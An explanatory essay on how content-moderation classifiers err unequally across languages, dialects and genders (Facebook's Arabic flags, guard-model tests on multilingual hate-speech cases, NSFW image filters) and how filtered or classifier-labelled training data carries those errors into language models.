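
According to *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. The figure comes from documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* attributes the wrongful flags to algorithms rather than moderators, dates the document to December 2020 and reports that Facebook disputes the number.

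Neither article makes clear what the 77% is a share of. It is probably the share of Facebook's flagged posts that were harmless. It is unlikely to be an FPR, because that would mean Facebook flagged three-quarters of all harmless posts in its third most common language. Suppose there are a million harmless Arabic posts and 1,000 that break the terrorism rules. A classifier with an FPR of 0.2% wrongly flags 2,000 posts. If it also catches 600 of the 1,000 violations, 2,000 of its 2,600 flags, or 77%, are wrong.

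On that reading, the problem would still be serious, because most people caught by the filter would have done nothing wrong. But the figure would not show that Arabic speakers fared worse than English speakers. Neither article gives an English figure for comparison, and the share of flags that are wrong rises when violations are rarer, even if both error rates stay the same.

Facebook's documents also recorded errors in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. The share among all removals could be lower, because people are probably more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong. Human review may not correct a classifier's errors. In one case, algorithms flagged a post in which a user, El Sokkari, criticised a conservative cleric in Egyptian Arabic, and human reviewers agreed that it promoted terrorism. An internal investigation later found that staff had misjudged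 90% of a set of his posts.

The same documents describe missed abuse in other languages. Facebook had no bank of slurs for Afghanistan, so it could not build filters for the worst violations there. It also struggled to detect Filipino domestic workers' reports of abuse by their employers, because it could not flag words in Tagalog.

### Reviewers who do not know the dialect

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, studied moderation in four languages with little training data. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) covers the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares Maghrebi Arabic with Kiswahili in Kenya and Tanzania, Tamil in India and Sri Lanka, and Quechua in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia. The researchers interviewed moderators,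 company staff and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

In the survey, 58% of Tamil speakers reported that a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42% of Quechua speakers, 41% of Maghrebi Arabic speakers and 22% of Kiswahili speakers. Concern about hate speech was high in all four groups, from about 76% of Kiswahili speakers to 82% of Tamil speakers, so even groups that reported fewer removals did not necessarily feel protected. The removals were self-reported, and some were presumably correct. The survey had no English-speaking comparison group.

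The interviews provide more detail about causes. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans reviewed most of the Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania. Companies expected a few Quechua speakers to cover varieties that differ greatly from one another and have no settled spelling. Some moderators working on Tamil content saw only an English machine translation and did not know the original language. Moderators had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift.

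Moderation rules written elsewhere caused some of the missed abuse. One company had translated its Quechua policy from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Former moderators recalled leaving harmful posts up because the offensive words had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule. Tamil users reported that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Under these rules, even a reviewer who understood every word of such a post would have labelled it acceptable.

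Labels produced in this way can become training data for classifiers. Elswah and colleagues report that companies increasingly ask contract moderators to annotate data for keyword filters and language models. If the same moderator misreads an unfamiliar dialect and follows a policy with no rule against caste abuse, a classifier trained on their labels learns both errors.

### How developers add a language

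The cheapest way to cover a new language is to machine-translate English examples that annotators have already labelled and keep the original labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that two recent families of guard models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, rely substantially on this method for their multilingual data. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard is reported to cover 119.

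Translating English training data into another language can cause both kinds of error. If the English data contains no caste-based abuse, the Tamil version won't either, so the classifier has little chance to learn what such abuse looks like. The Tamil version will also lack harmless Tamil expressions that resemble threats, so the classifier may wrongly flag them. Translation can also make a label wrong, for example if a slur turns into a neutral word but the sentence keeps its "hateful" label. Translated sentences also rarely look like real posts, in which people mix languages, write in dialect or use another language's alphabet.

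Collecting original text is harder. About 64% of websites are in English, although only 16% of the world's population speaks it, and much of the online text in other languages is machine-translated or scanned with errors. Elswah and colleagues met researchers who had collected examples of their own dialects and had enlisted students and friends to label them. Many of these researchers felt that technology companies ignored their work.

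AfriHate (2025), a larger project of this kind, contains datasets of hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the regional culture. Sabadin and colleagues report that AfriHate found large differences in model performance between languages, so labels from native speakers alone did not make classifiers work equally well in all of them. AfriHate also noted that parts of the Global South suffer from a lack of moderation and from censorship by keyword filters that ignore context.

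### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error with HateCheck, the suite of short test cases, and its extension to ten more languages, for which native speakers wrote or validated the cases. For each language, they used 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate and 138 to 145 sentences of implicit hate, without slurs or explicit insults.

They tested a list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard. For each language, they compared how well a system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones (its AUC) with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences a person labels hateful and the share of harmless sentences they label harmless. It equals AUC for yes-or-no judgements, so the two can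 be compared, but the comparison slightly favours the systems because their AUC reflects the whole ranking rather than a single cutoff.

Of the 55 system-language pairs, 51 fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the human standard was unusually low because the annotators had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

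The table shows how often the two larger guard models flagged each set of cases in five of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful flagged | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful flagged | Native speakers' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 91.4% | 60.7% | 99.3% | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 90.7% | 63.5% | 95.7% | 0.93 |
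| Dutch | 25.1% | 90.0% | 58.9% | 97.9% | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 36.6% | 69.0% | 84.1% | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 22.9% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 0.92 |

In English, Qwen3Guard flagged hateful cases more than three times as often as harmless ones. In romanised Hindi (Hindi written in the Latin alphabet), it flagged both at almost the same rate, so a moderator could learn very little from a flag. PolyGuard flagged far more in every language, but it could also barely separate hateful cases from harmless ones in romanised Hindi. Qwen3Guard's threshold therefore gives Hindi speakers little protection, while PolyGuard's gives them somewhat more protection but many more wrongful flags.

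Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the larger models raised the AUC only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and left it at 0.54 in romanised Hindi (0.5 is chance). Across the other nine languages, the average rose from 0.65 to 0.81 for both larger models. Arabic and Hindi are both among the 17 languages PolyGuard was trained on. Translated training data can't be the whole explanation, since PolyGuard reached 0.79 in Polish and 0.85 in Dutch. The Latin script probably explains some of the difficulty with Hindi, but the study did not test why the models did so badly in Arabic.

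Sabadin and colleagues present PolyGuard's Arabic results as an example of both failures. PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed 15.9% of the implicit hate, compared with at most 5.7% in every other language except Hindi. The evidence for the missed hate is stronger than the evidence for the wrongful flags. One of the eleven languages had to rank worst, even if only by chance, and in the researchers' own test, PolyGuard's wrongful flags varied no more across languages than chance would produce. A safer reading is that Arabic speakers get about as many wrongful flags as everyone else but less protection.

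All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin is its chief executive, Harding its chief scientific officer and Kingston a senior adviser. They therefore have an interest in the paper's broader argument, which these tests do not establish, that classifiers should look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. However, they used public test cases and released their code. A bigger limitation is that developers built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech on social media. The harmless cases are also deliberately difficult, so there is no reason to expect a guard model to flag 69% of ordinary Arabic posts.

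### When a low false positive rate is a bad sign

Four of the five systems wrongly flagged Romanised Hindi less often than any other language. The word list's Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, so they matched nothing. As a result, the list had a false positive rate of zero but also missed every hateful case. Someone who compared only false positives would conclude that these systems treat Hindi speakers best, even though the systems recognise little of what those speakers write in Roman script.

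The toxicity classifier did the reverse, missing only 18.6% of the hateful cases in romanised Hindi but flagging 57.7% of the harmless ones. It would have looked good in an audit that measured only missed hate.

Platforms are more likely to notice wrongful removals than missed abuse. Someone whose post is removed can appeal, and a successful appeal leaves a record of the mistake. A threat that a filter misses leaves no record unless somebody reports it. BSR found that Meta had no specific measure of missed violations. About two-thirds of respondents to the survey by Elswah and colleagues had reported content, and Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms had ignored them.

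When classifiers miss abuse in some languages, the same rules protect people unequally. If a platform bans threats but can detect them only in English, the ban does not protect a person threatened in Dari. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report, which found that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified such content.

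Weak moderation can benefit people who post, especially those who want to criticise a government and fear wrongful removal, but it harms the people whom abusive posts target. In Afghanistan or Ethiopia, the people posting and the people targeted may belong to different ethnic groups and speak different languages.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta's newer moderation systems could reduce these problems or repeat them. In its March 2026 announcement, Meta said the systems could adapt to regional code words, slang and the nuances of small subcultures. This is plausible because a large language model has usually seen far more text in a language than an older classifier learned from. The open models in the study by Sabadin and colleagues did poorly in Arabic, but they had at most 8 billion parameters, so those results may not apply to much larger systems.

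The labels are still a concern. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a Financial Times report that Meta trained the new models on past decisions by human reviewers. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that these included decisions on appeals. Appeals can correct a wrong label, but only if someone appeals and the second reviewer understands the post. If Meta also trained on decisions that nobody appealed, the new models could repeat the errors BSR described.

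Harrison Dupré reports that the Meta employees who criticised AI moderation outside English in November 2026 also told the Guardian that users now found it harder to get mistakes fixed, and that some teams had shrunk by half. In May, Meta had announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in platform safety teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The employees' accounts are anonymous and include no error rates. Meta replied that its new systems make an average of 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations.

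An average can't settle the disagreement, because mistakes can fall overall while rising in a particular language. With invented numbers:

| | Mistakes by human reviewers | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| One less common language | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Comparing an AI system with human reviewers is a weak test if the reviewers don't know the dialect, because the system can make fewer mistakes than they do and still make many. If Meta also checked the AI's decisions in Palestinian Arabic against the judgement of Moroccan reviewers, both could misread a post in the same way, and the test would record no error.

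Meta could answer the employees by publishing both error rates for each language and major dialect. It would need native speakers to label random samples of posts, including posts that no system had flagged, since missed abuse appears only among those. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language would give an 80% chance of detecting a language with a rate of 20%, and about 800 would do the same for a rate of 15%. Each kind of error needs its own sample, and because violations are rare, finding several hundred of them in a random sample would take much more labelling. The researchers also want the risk assessments that EU law requires of large platforms to report performance by language.

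## Do image filters show the same pattern?

Image filters also learn from examples that people collected and labelled, and they too make more errors on some groups than on others. Most of the evidence concerns classifiers that detect nudity or "raciness" (how sexually suggestive a picture is). In published tests, these classifiers usually flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. The likely cause is training data in which many of the pictures of women are sexual, but developers have disclosed too little about that data for outsiders to be sure.

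### Where the pictures come from

One common source of training data for filters that detect NSFW ("not safe for work") images is the NSFW Data Scraper, a free set of scripts that downloads pictures in five categories: pornography, pornographic drawings, "sexy" pictures, neutral pictures and harmless drawings. Synced (2019) put the resulting dataset at more than 220,000 images. Nobody labels them one by one. In a freeCodeCamp tutorial, the developer Gant Laborde explains that the images come already labelled from Reddit forums, whose members only loosely keep posts on topic, and warns of errors. alex000kim, who wrote the scraper, calls the categories "loosely defined" in *NSFW Data Scraper*. The "sexy" category includes both nude photos and bikinis, and Synced also lists beach volleyball.

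LAION, a non-profit that publishes huge collections of captioned web images, automated the labelling further. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, which are close together when the text fits the picture. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how the team searched its previous collection for images close to keywords for five similar categories. This produced most of a training set of 682,000 images, including 207,969 labelled "porn" and 37,914 labelled "sexy", both of which the team counted as NSFW. A picture could therefore become an example of unsafe content because CLIP placed it near a keyword for "sexy". The collection was also already skewed. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that searching it for "Desi", "Nun" or "Latina" repeatedly brought up NSFW images.

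Human labelling is harder to examine. Yahoo describes the training images for its *open_nsfw* classifier as "editorially labelled" but withholds them because of their content. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yahoo's classifier labelled 160,000 images for the first stage of training another classifier, NudeNet. The NudeNet dataset contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of them were known or suspected abusive images of minors, which suggests that nobody had vetted the collection properly.

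### How a woman's body can become the signal

Suppose a team collects 400 pictures from pornography sites and 600 from a general photo site, and labels all of them correctly. With invented numbers:

| | Sexual | Harmless | Share that is sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that include women | 340 | 210 | 62% |
| Pictures of men only | 60 | 390 | 13% |

In the training data, a woman's face or body predicts the NSFW label, much as the word "gay" predicted toxicity in the Wikipedia comments. Nudity would predict it better, but the model is unlikely to learn the difference if harmless pictures of women at the beach or the doctor's are rare, or are labeled "sexy" and counted as unsafe.

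The same mechanism can work against other groups. In a profile for TIME, Perrigo, Popli and colleagues (2023) describe how Inioluwa Deborah Raji, while an intern at the machine-learning company Clarifai in 2017, noticed that a model for detecting explicit images disproportionately flagged harmless pictures of people of colour. Raji told Silicon Republic that the "safe" examples were stock photos of mostly white people, while the performers in the pornographic examples were more diverse. Her account carries some weight because she worked on the model, but it is a recollection rather than a controlled test.

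### The Guardian's photographs

In February 2023, the Guardian published an investigation of image services that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. The text is available as the Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). The data scientist Gianluca Mauro and the reporter Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photos through the services, showing men and women in underwear, exercising, or having medical tests that involve partial nudity. Microsoft's service gave these scores:

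| Picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Two women in underwear | 96% racy |
| Two men in underwear | 14% racy |
| Mauro, bare-chested in long trousers | under 22% racy |
| Mauro wearing a bra | 97% racy |
| Mauro with the bra held beside him | 99% racy |
| A pregnant belly | 90% sexually suggestive |
| A demonstration of a clinical breast examination | 82% explicitly sexual |

The breast examination picture came from the US National Cancer Institute. Google's service gave it the highest raciness score, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Amazon's label may be correct, since a picture can show nudity without being sexual, but a website that blocks all nudity would still lose the medical advice.

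The bra pictures are the most informative because the man stays the same and one item changes, as in a swap test. They suggest that Microsoft's classifier had learned to treat the garment itself as racy. The two underwear pictures show different people, so any difference in pose or clothing could explain part of the gap.

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that initial results did not suggest a disproportionate rate of false positives for women. Google said it was continuing to improve its classifiers. Amazon said its service only labels what it detects and leaves human moderators to decide what is appropriate. The journalistic investigation used a small sample and reported striking individual scores rather than error rates, so it can't refute Crampton's statement, but Microsoft gave no figures to support it.

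The journalists also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the women's picture got eight views and the men's got 655. But many things affect how far a single post spreads, and LinkedIn did not confirm that it had used the raciness score.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suggested to the Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures, and that they might see a man working out as fit and a woman working out as racy. This would be a labelling problem, unlike the skewed sampling in the example above. Either problem could produce the scores the journalists saw.

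### Error rates by gender, skin tone and age

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured false positive rates for three openly available classifiers. NSFW-CNN was trained on images collected with the NSFW Data Scraper. CLIP-classifier, which LAION supplied with its dataset, adds a small trained network to CLIP. CLIP-distance, the safety check that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion, has no NSFW training of its own and flags any image that CLIP places too close to any of 17 undisclosed concepts.

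The test pictures came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a public dataset of varied web images, and MSCOCO, a public dataset of common objects in everyday scenes. Annotators had labeled the gender, skin tone and age of the people in the pictures based on appearance. Leu and colleagues treated every picture as harmless and counted each flag as an error.

| Classifier | GCC: women | GCC: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
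|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

On GCC, CLIP-classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men. The paper's total for flagged GCC pictures is 39 higher than these rates imply, but even if all 39 showed men, the ratio would still be about 15. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features associated with femininity. Leu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture had influenced CLIP-classifier, and the maps centred on faces. In one picture, the map centred on a woman's face, although the man beside her showed much more skin.

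The two CLIP-based filters use the same image encoder, but the gap on GCC is 17.9 percentage points for CLIP-classifier, which has a trained network, and 1.4 points for CLIP-distance, which doesn't. This suggests that most of CLIP-classifier's gap came from its NSFW training examples. The comparison is imperfect because the filters also use different thresholds. Of 11,685 pictures without people, CLIP-distance flagged 131 and CLIP-classifier flagged one. It is also unclear which images CLIP-classifier was trained on. Leu and colleagues put the number at about 242,000 and found no explanation of how LAION chose them, so they may not be the 682,000 images that LAION described.

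Error rates also depend on the definition of NSFW. The audit counted an image as flagged by NSFW-CNN only if its "porn" score exceeded 0.7, so an image with a high "sexy" score counted as safe. NSFW-CNN's error rates would probably have been higher under LAION's rule, which treats both categories as unsafe.

The audit did not control for clothing, which may explain some of the gap if women in web photos wear more revealing clothes than men. But GCC's creators had already removed pictures that triggered a pornography detector, which may have excluded many of the women most likely to be flagged. To control for clothing, an auditor could compare women and men with similar amounts of visible skin. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) offers a suitable measure, the number of pixels showing exposed skin, excluding the face, divided by the total number showing the person.

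The GCC results for skin tone and age are less consistent:

| Classifier | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Age 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 8.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often, the reverse of what Raji saw at Clarifai. Different training sources could explain the difference. But only 1,048 of the GCC pictures showed people with darker skin, and NSFW-CNN flagged only one of them (0.1%). The comparison also didn't separate skin tone from gender, so a different mix of women and men in the two groups could produce a gap. Many of the flagged children were babies who were undressed or in nappies.

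Leu and colleagues did not measure how often the classifiers miss explicit images, because reliable NSFW test sets are scarce and downloading such images raises ethical problems, so it is unclear whether the classifiers also miss fewer explicit pictures of women. Riccio and colleagues tested three classifiers on artistic nudity and also found a gender bias, as well as a bias related to artistic style.

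### Which pictures filters remove from training data

Developers of image generators use similar classifiers to clean their training data. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained filters for sexual and violent images, starting with a few hundred labelled examples of each kind and adding images that were hard for the current filter to classify. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in more sexualised contexts, and that the filters may also have been biased. The caption counts can't separate these two causes. However, OpenAI had set the thresholds to catch nearly all harmful images, and it says that most of the images removed did not break its rules. Wrongful flags therefore probably account for some of the difference.

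A filter that isn't designed to detect harm can also remove more of some groups' data than others'. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines DataComp, a public project for building image-text datasets. DataComp's CLIP filter scores how well each picture matches its caption and keeps the highest-scoring 30%. Hong and colleagues ran the filter on 12.8 million pairs and compared the share it kept for each group. It kept a much smaller share of pairs whose captions included words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" than of pairs whose captions included other identity terms.

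The researchers used Amazon's face-analysis service to estimate gender and age in about 11,000 images with a single face. Pictures classed as male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than those classed as female. There were 42% more male pictures than female ones before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Girls passed more often than boys, but older women passed less often than older men. In a second analysis, based on CLIP's own groupings, pictures associated with Asian people had the lowest pass rate, followed by those associated with white, Latino and Black people. These figures depend on software guesses about identity, and some groups' pictures may pass less often because they come from websites with poorer captions.

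DataComp had already applied a separate NSFW filter. Hong and colleagues did not measure how it affected different groups, but they found that it had missed explicit material. In a sample of 400,000 pairs, 211 had sexually explicit captions, and 11 of those also passed the CLIP filter.

### Have the gaps closed?

No public audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to give error rates by gender for a current commercial image service. The closest is a count in Dataconomy's *What AI really sees in teen photos* (2025). The company Family Orbit ran 130,194 images of the kind teenagers share through version 7.0 of Amazon's moderation model, which flagged more than 18,103 of them. The model flagged sexual content seven times as often as violence, but the count doesn't show how many flags were wrong or whether girls received more of them. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared two newer image classifiers with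 a demographically diverse set of raters, but it broke down results by who was rating, not by who was in the picture.

Older classifiers and datasets remain in use. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw* documents a data-filtering tool built on LAION's CLIP-based detector, apparently the one with the largest gender gap in Leu and colleagues' audit. Nyckel trained its commercial classifier on data from the NSFW Data Scraper, according to its *Identify porn using AI*. *MONET* (2026), a large new image dataset, was filtered with three NSFW detectors, one of them developed in-house.

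Researchers also use these classifiers to measure how sexualised other images are. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) reported that Google's own software rated pictures from searches for "Brazilian women" or "Thai women" as racier than those from searches for "American women". *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a detector that Laborde released in 2018 to compare AI-generated pictures of women and men. If a detector already scores women higher, part of any difference it measures between women and men comes from the detector.

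Microsoft's raciness scores were used to train at least one newer classifier, which OpenAI built to catch racy DALL·E 3 pictures before users saw them. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the team first labelled generated pictures by whether a text filter had judged the prompt unsafe. Unsafe prompts often produced harmless pictures, so the team checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a threshold for Microsoft's score, then used the score to relabel the data. On one test set, wrongful flags fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. OpenAI gave no figures by gender, so it is unknown whether the new classifier has a gender gap that came from Microsoft's scores.

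Platforms' own models are proprietary, as Riccio and colleagues point out, so researchers test open ones instead. The link between training data and the treatment of women by commercial services is therefore an inference from how open classifiers were built and how they fail. To test that inference, an outsider would need to know how many of the training pictures of women were harmless, who labelled them and what counted as racy.

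## What happens when one classifier filters or labels the data for the next?

A classifier can pass its errors on to later systems. If it filters a language model's training text, the model trains on less of whatever the filter wrongly removed. If developers use its scores as labels, a new classifier learns to repeat its mistakes. If they then test the new system with the old classifier, those mistakes count as correct answers. Researchers have measured the effects of filtering directly, but the evidence on labelling and testing is less complete.

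### The C4 blocklist

C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a collection of 365 million English web documents that Google researchers used to train the language model T5. They built it from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and discarded every document that contained any word on a blocklist. The blocklist, originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words, is the same list of mostly sexual words that flagged so many sentences about transgender people.

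In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. That version has 30 million more documents. They sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

To find out which identity terms the blocklist affected most, they used pointwise mutual information:

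PMI = log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))]

A value of zero means that documents with the term are no more likely to be removed than others. Terms for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had higher values than terms for race or ethnicity. The team also read a small sample of the removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex relationships and marriage, but most of the sample was the kind of text the blocklist was meant to remove.

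The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that Blodgett's dialect model labeled as AAE and 32% of those it labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labeled as white-aligned English. These are not false positive rates, because they include any documents that the blocklist was right to remove.

The dialect model is also less reliable on web pages than on the tweets it was trained on. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of AAE to check documents the model had classed as AAE. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the model rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% figure is therefore partly based on pages that were not written in AAE.

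The blocklist also explains little of why AAE is so rare in C4. Deas and colleagues classed 0.11% of documents as AAE in the version without the blocklist and 0.08% in the version with it. Most of the shortage must come from the choice of web pages or from other cleaning steps, such as discarding any page that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English.

### How filtering affected language models

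In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how filtering the training text affects a model. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, removed those that scored above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest filter left only 22% of the documents. Just 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so Perspective had rated over 99% of the documents this filter removed as more likely harmless than toxic.

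The team then measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text badly:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words). Before any Perspective filtering, the loss was 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones. This means that the model gave a typical token in an AAE tweet a bit less than half the probability it gave one in a white-aligned tweet. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on AAE.

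The results for gender are clearer because there was almost no gap before filtering. The unfiltered model's loss was 3.414 on Wikipedia sentences about female actors and 3.412 on those about male actors. After filtering, the loss was higher on sentences about female actors than on those about male actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward.

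A model can treat a group badly even if its loss on texts about that group rises only slightly. Welbl and colleagues showed that if a filter on a model's output accepts any given text with probability at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens cannot rise by more than −(ln ε)/n. Suppose a filter blocks each 100-token text about women with 99% probability. The loss on those texts can then rise by at most 0.046 per token, although the model has almost stopped producing them.

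In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods that developers apply after a model's initial training, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One continued the training on harmless comments, two steered the model's choice of words, and one generated ten replies and kept the least toxic. All four relied on labels from the Civil Comments collection.

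The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. To test the effect of dialect, they compared tweets in AAE with equivalents in white-aligned English, so differences in subject matter cannot explain the result. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions as on the white-aligned ones before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of the other steering method. Few developers would use a setting that damages a model this much, but the ratio rose steadily as the researchers strengthened the setting. Crowdworkers also found that detoxified models continued AAE prompts less well than white-aligned ones, especially in staying on topic.

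Both studies are old and used models that are tiny by current standards. A larger model trained on far more text might learn a dialect well even after a filter removes much of the text written in it, but neither study could test this.

### Filters on newer training data

More recent studies have looked at the filtered data rather than the models trained on it. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open training corpora and found that AAE was rare in all of them. Even in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, it made up only 0.18% of documents. They ran 16 automated filters, for language, toxicity or general quality, on AAE and white-aligned documents from that corpus, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE. This comparison used average scores, so it doesn't show how many documents each filter would remove at the threshold a developer would choose.

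In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted removals by identifying named people in web pages from August 2024 and applying seven filters. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
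| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, threshold of 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The Dolma classifier learned from Jigsaw's labelled comments, and developers used the Dolma corpus to train the open language model OLMo. Jigsaw's choice of comments and annotators therefore affected the text used to train OLMo years later. Not all of the gender gap is error, however. Among Western women, the occupation that the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, so some of the removed sentences were probably sexual.

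Perspective removed almost nothing at a threshold of 0.8, and about equally little from each group. Welbl and colleagues measured damage at much stricter thresholds, so their measurements are a poor guide to the effects of mild filtering. The Wikipedia filter removed more mentions of men than of women, but it kept about 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students review flagged sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those that the training-data filters caught. By design, the sample included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the share of all flags that are wrong could be much lower. In the same study, the C4 blocklist agreed moderately with two of the three guard models. A guard model in the finished product would therefore also block some of the text that a developer removes before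 training.

Filtering can also reduce bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), researchers removed all toxic sentences, 3.39% of the total, from the training data of small language models. Measured bias fell significantly, while performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the benefit came from removing toxic text, not from having less text. A model trained this way could express fewer prejudices and still be worse at understanding AAE.

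Outsiders cannot repeat these tests on the leading AI companies' training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent developers rarely release their filtering code or its results.

### Testing a system with the classifier that trained it

In their 2026 review of 241 papers on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels, including for methods that make language models less toxic, and then evaluated the resulting models on Perspective's scores or on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled.

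Welbl and colleagues' study contains part of this loop. They filtered C4 with Perspective because it most closely matched their automatic test, which also used Perspective. To avoid this overlap when filtering the model's output, they used a separate BERT classifier, but they trained it on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was also trained on Jigsaw's datasets, so switching from one of these tools to another doesn't provide an independent check.

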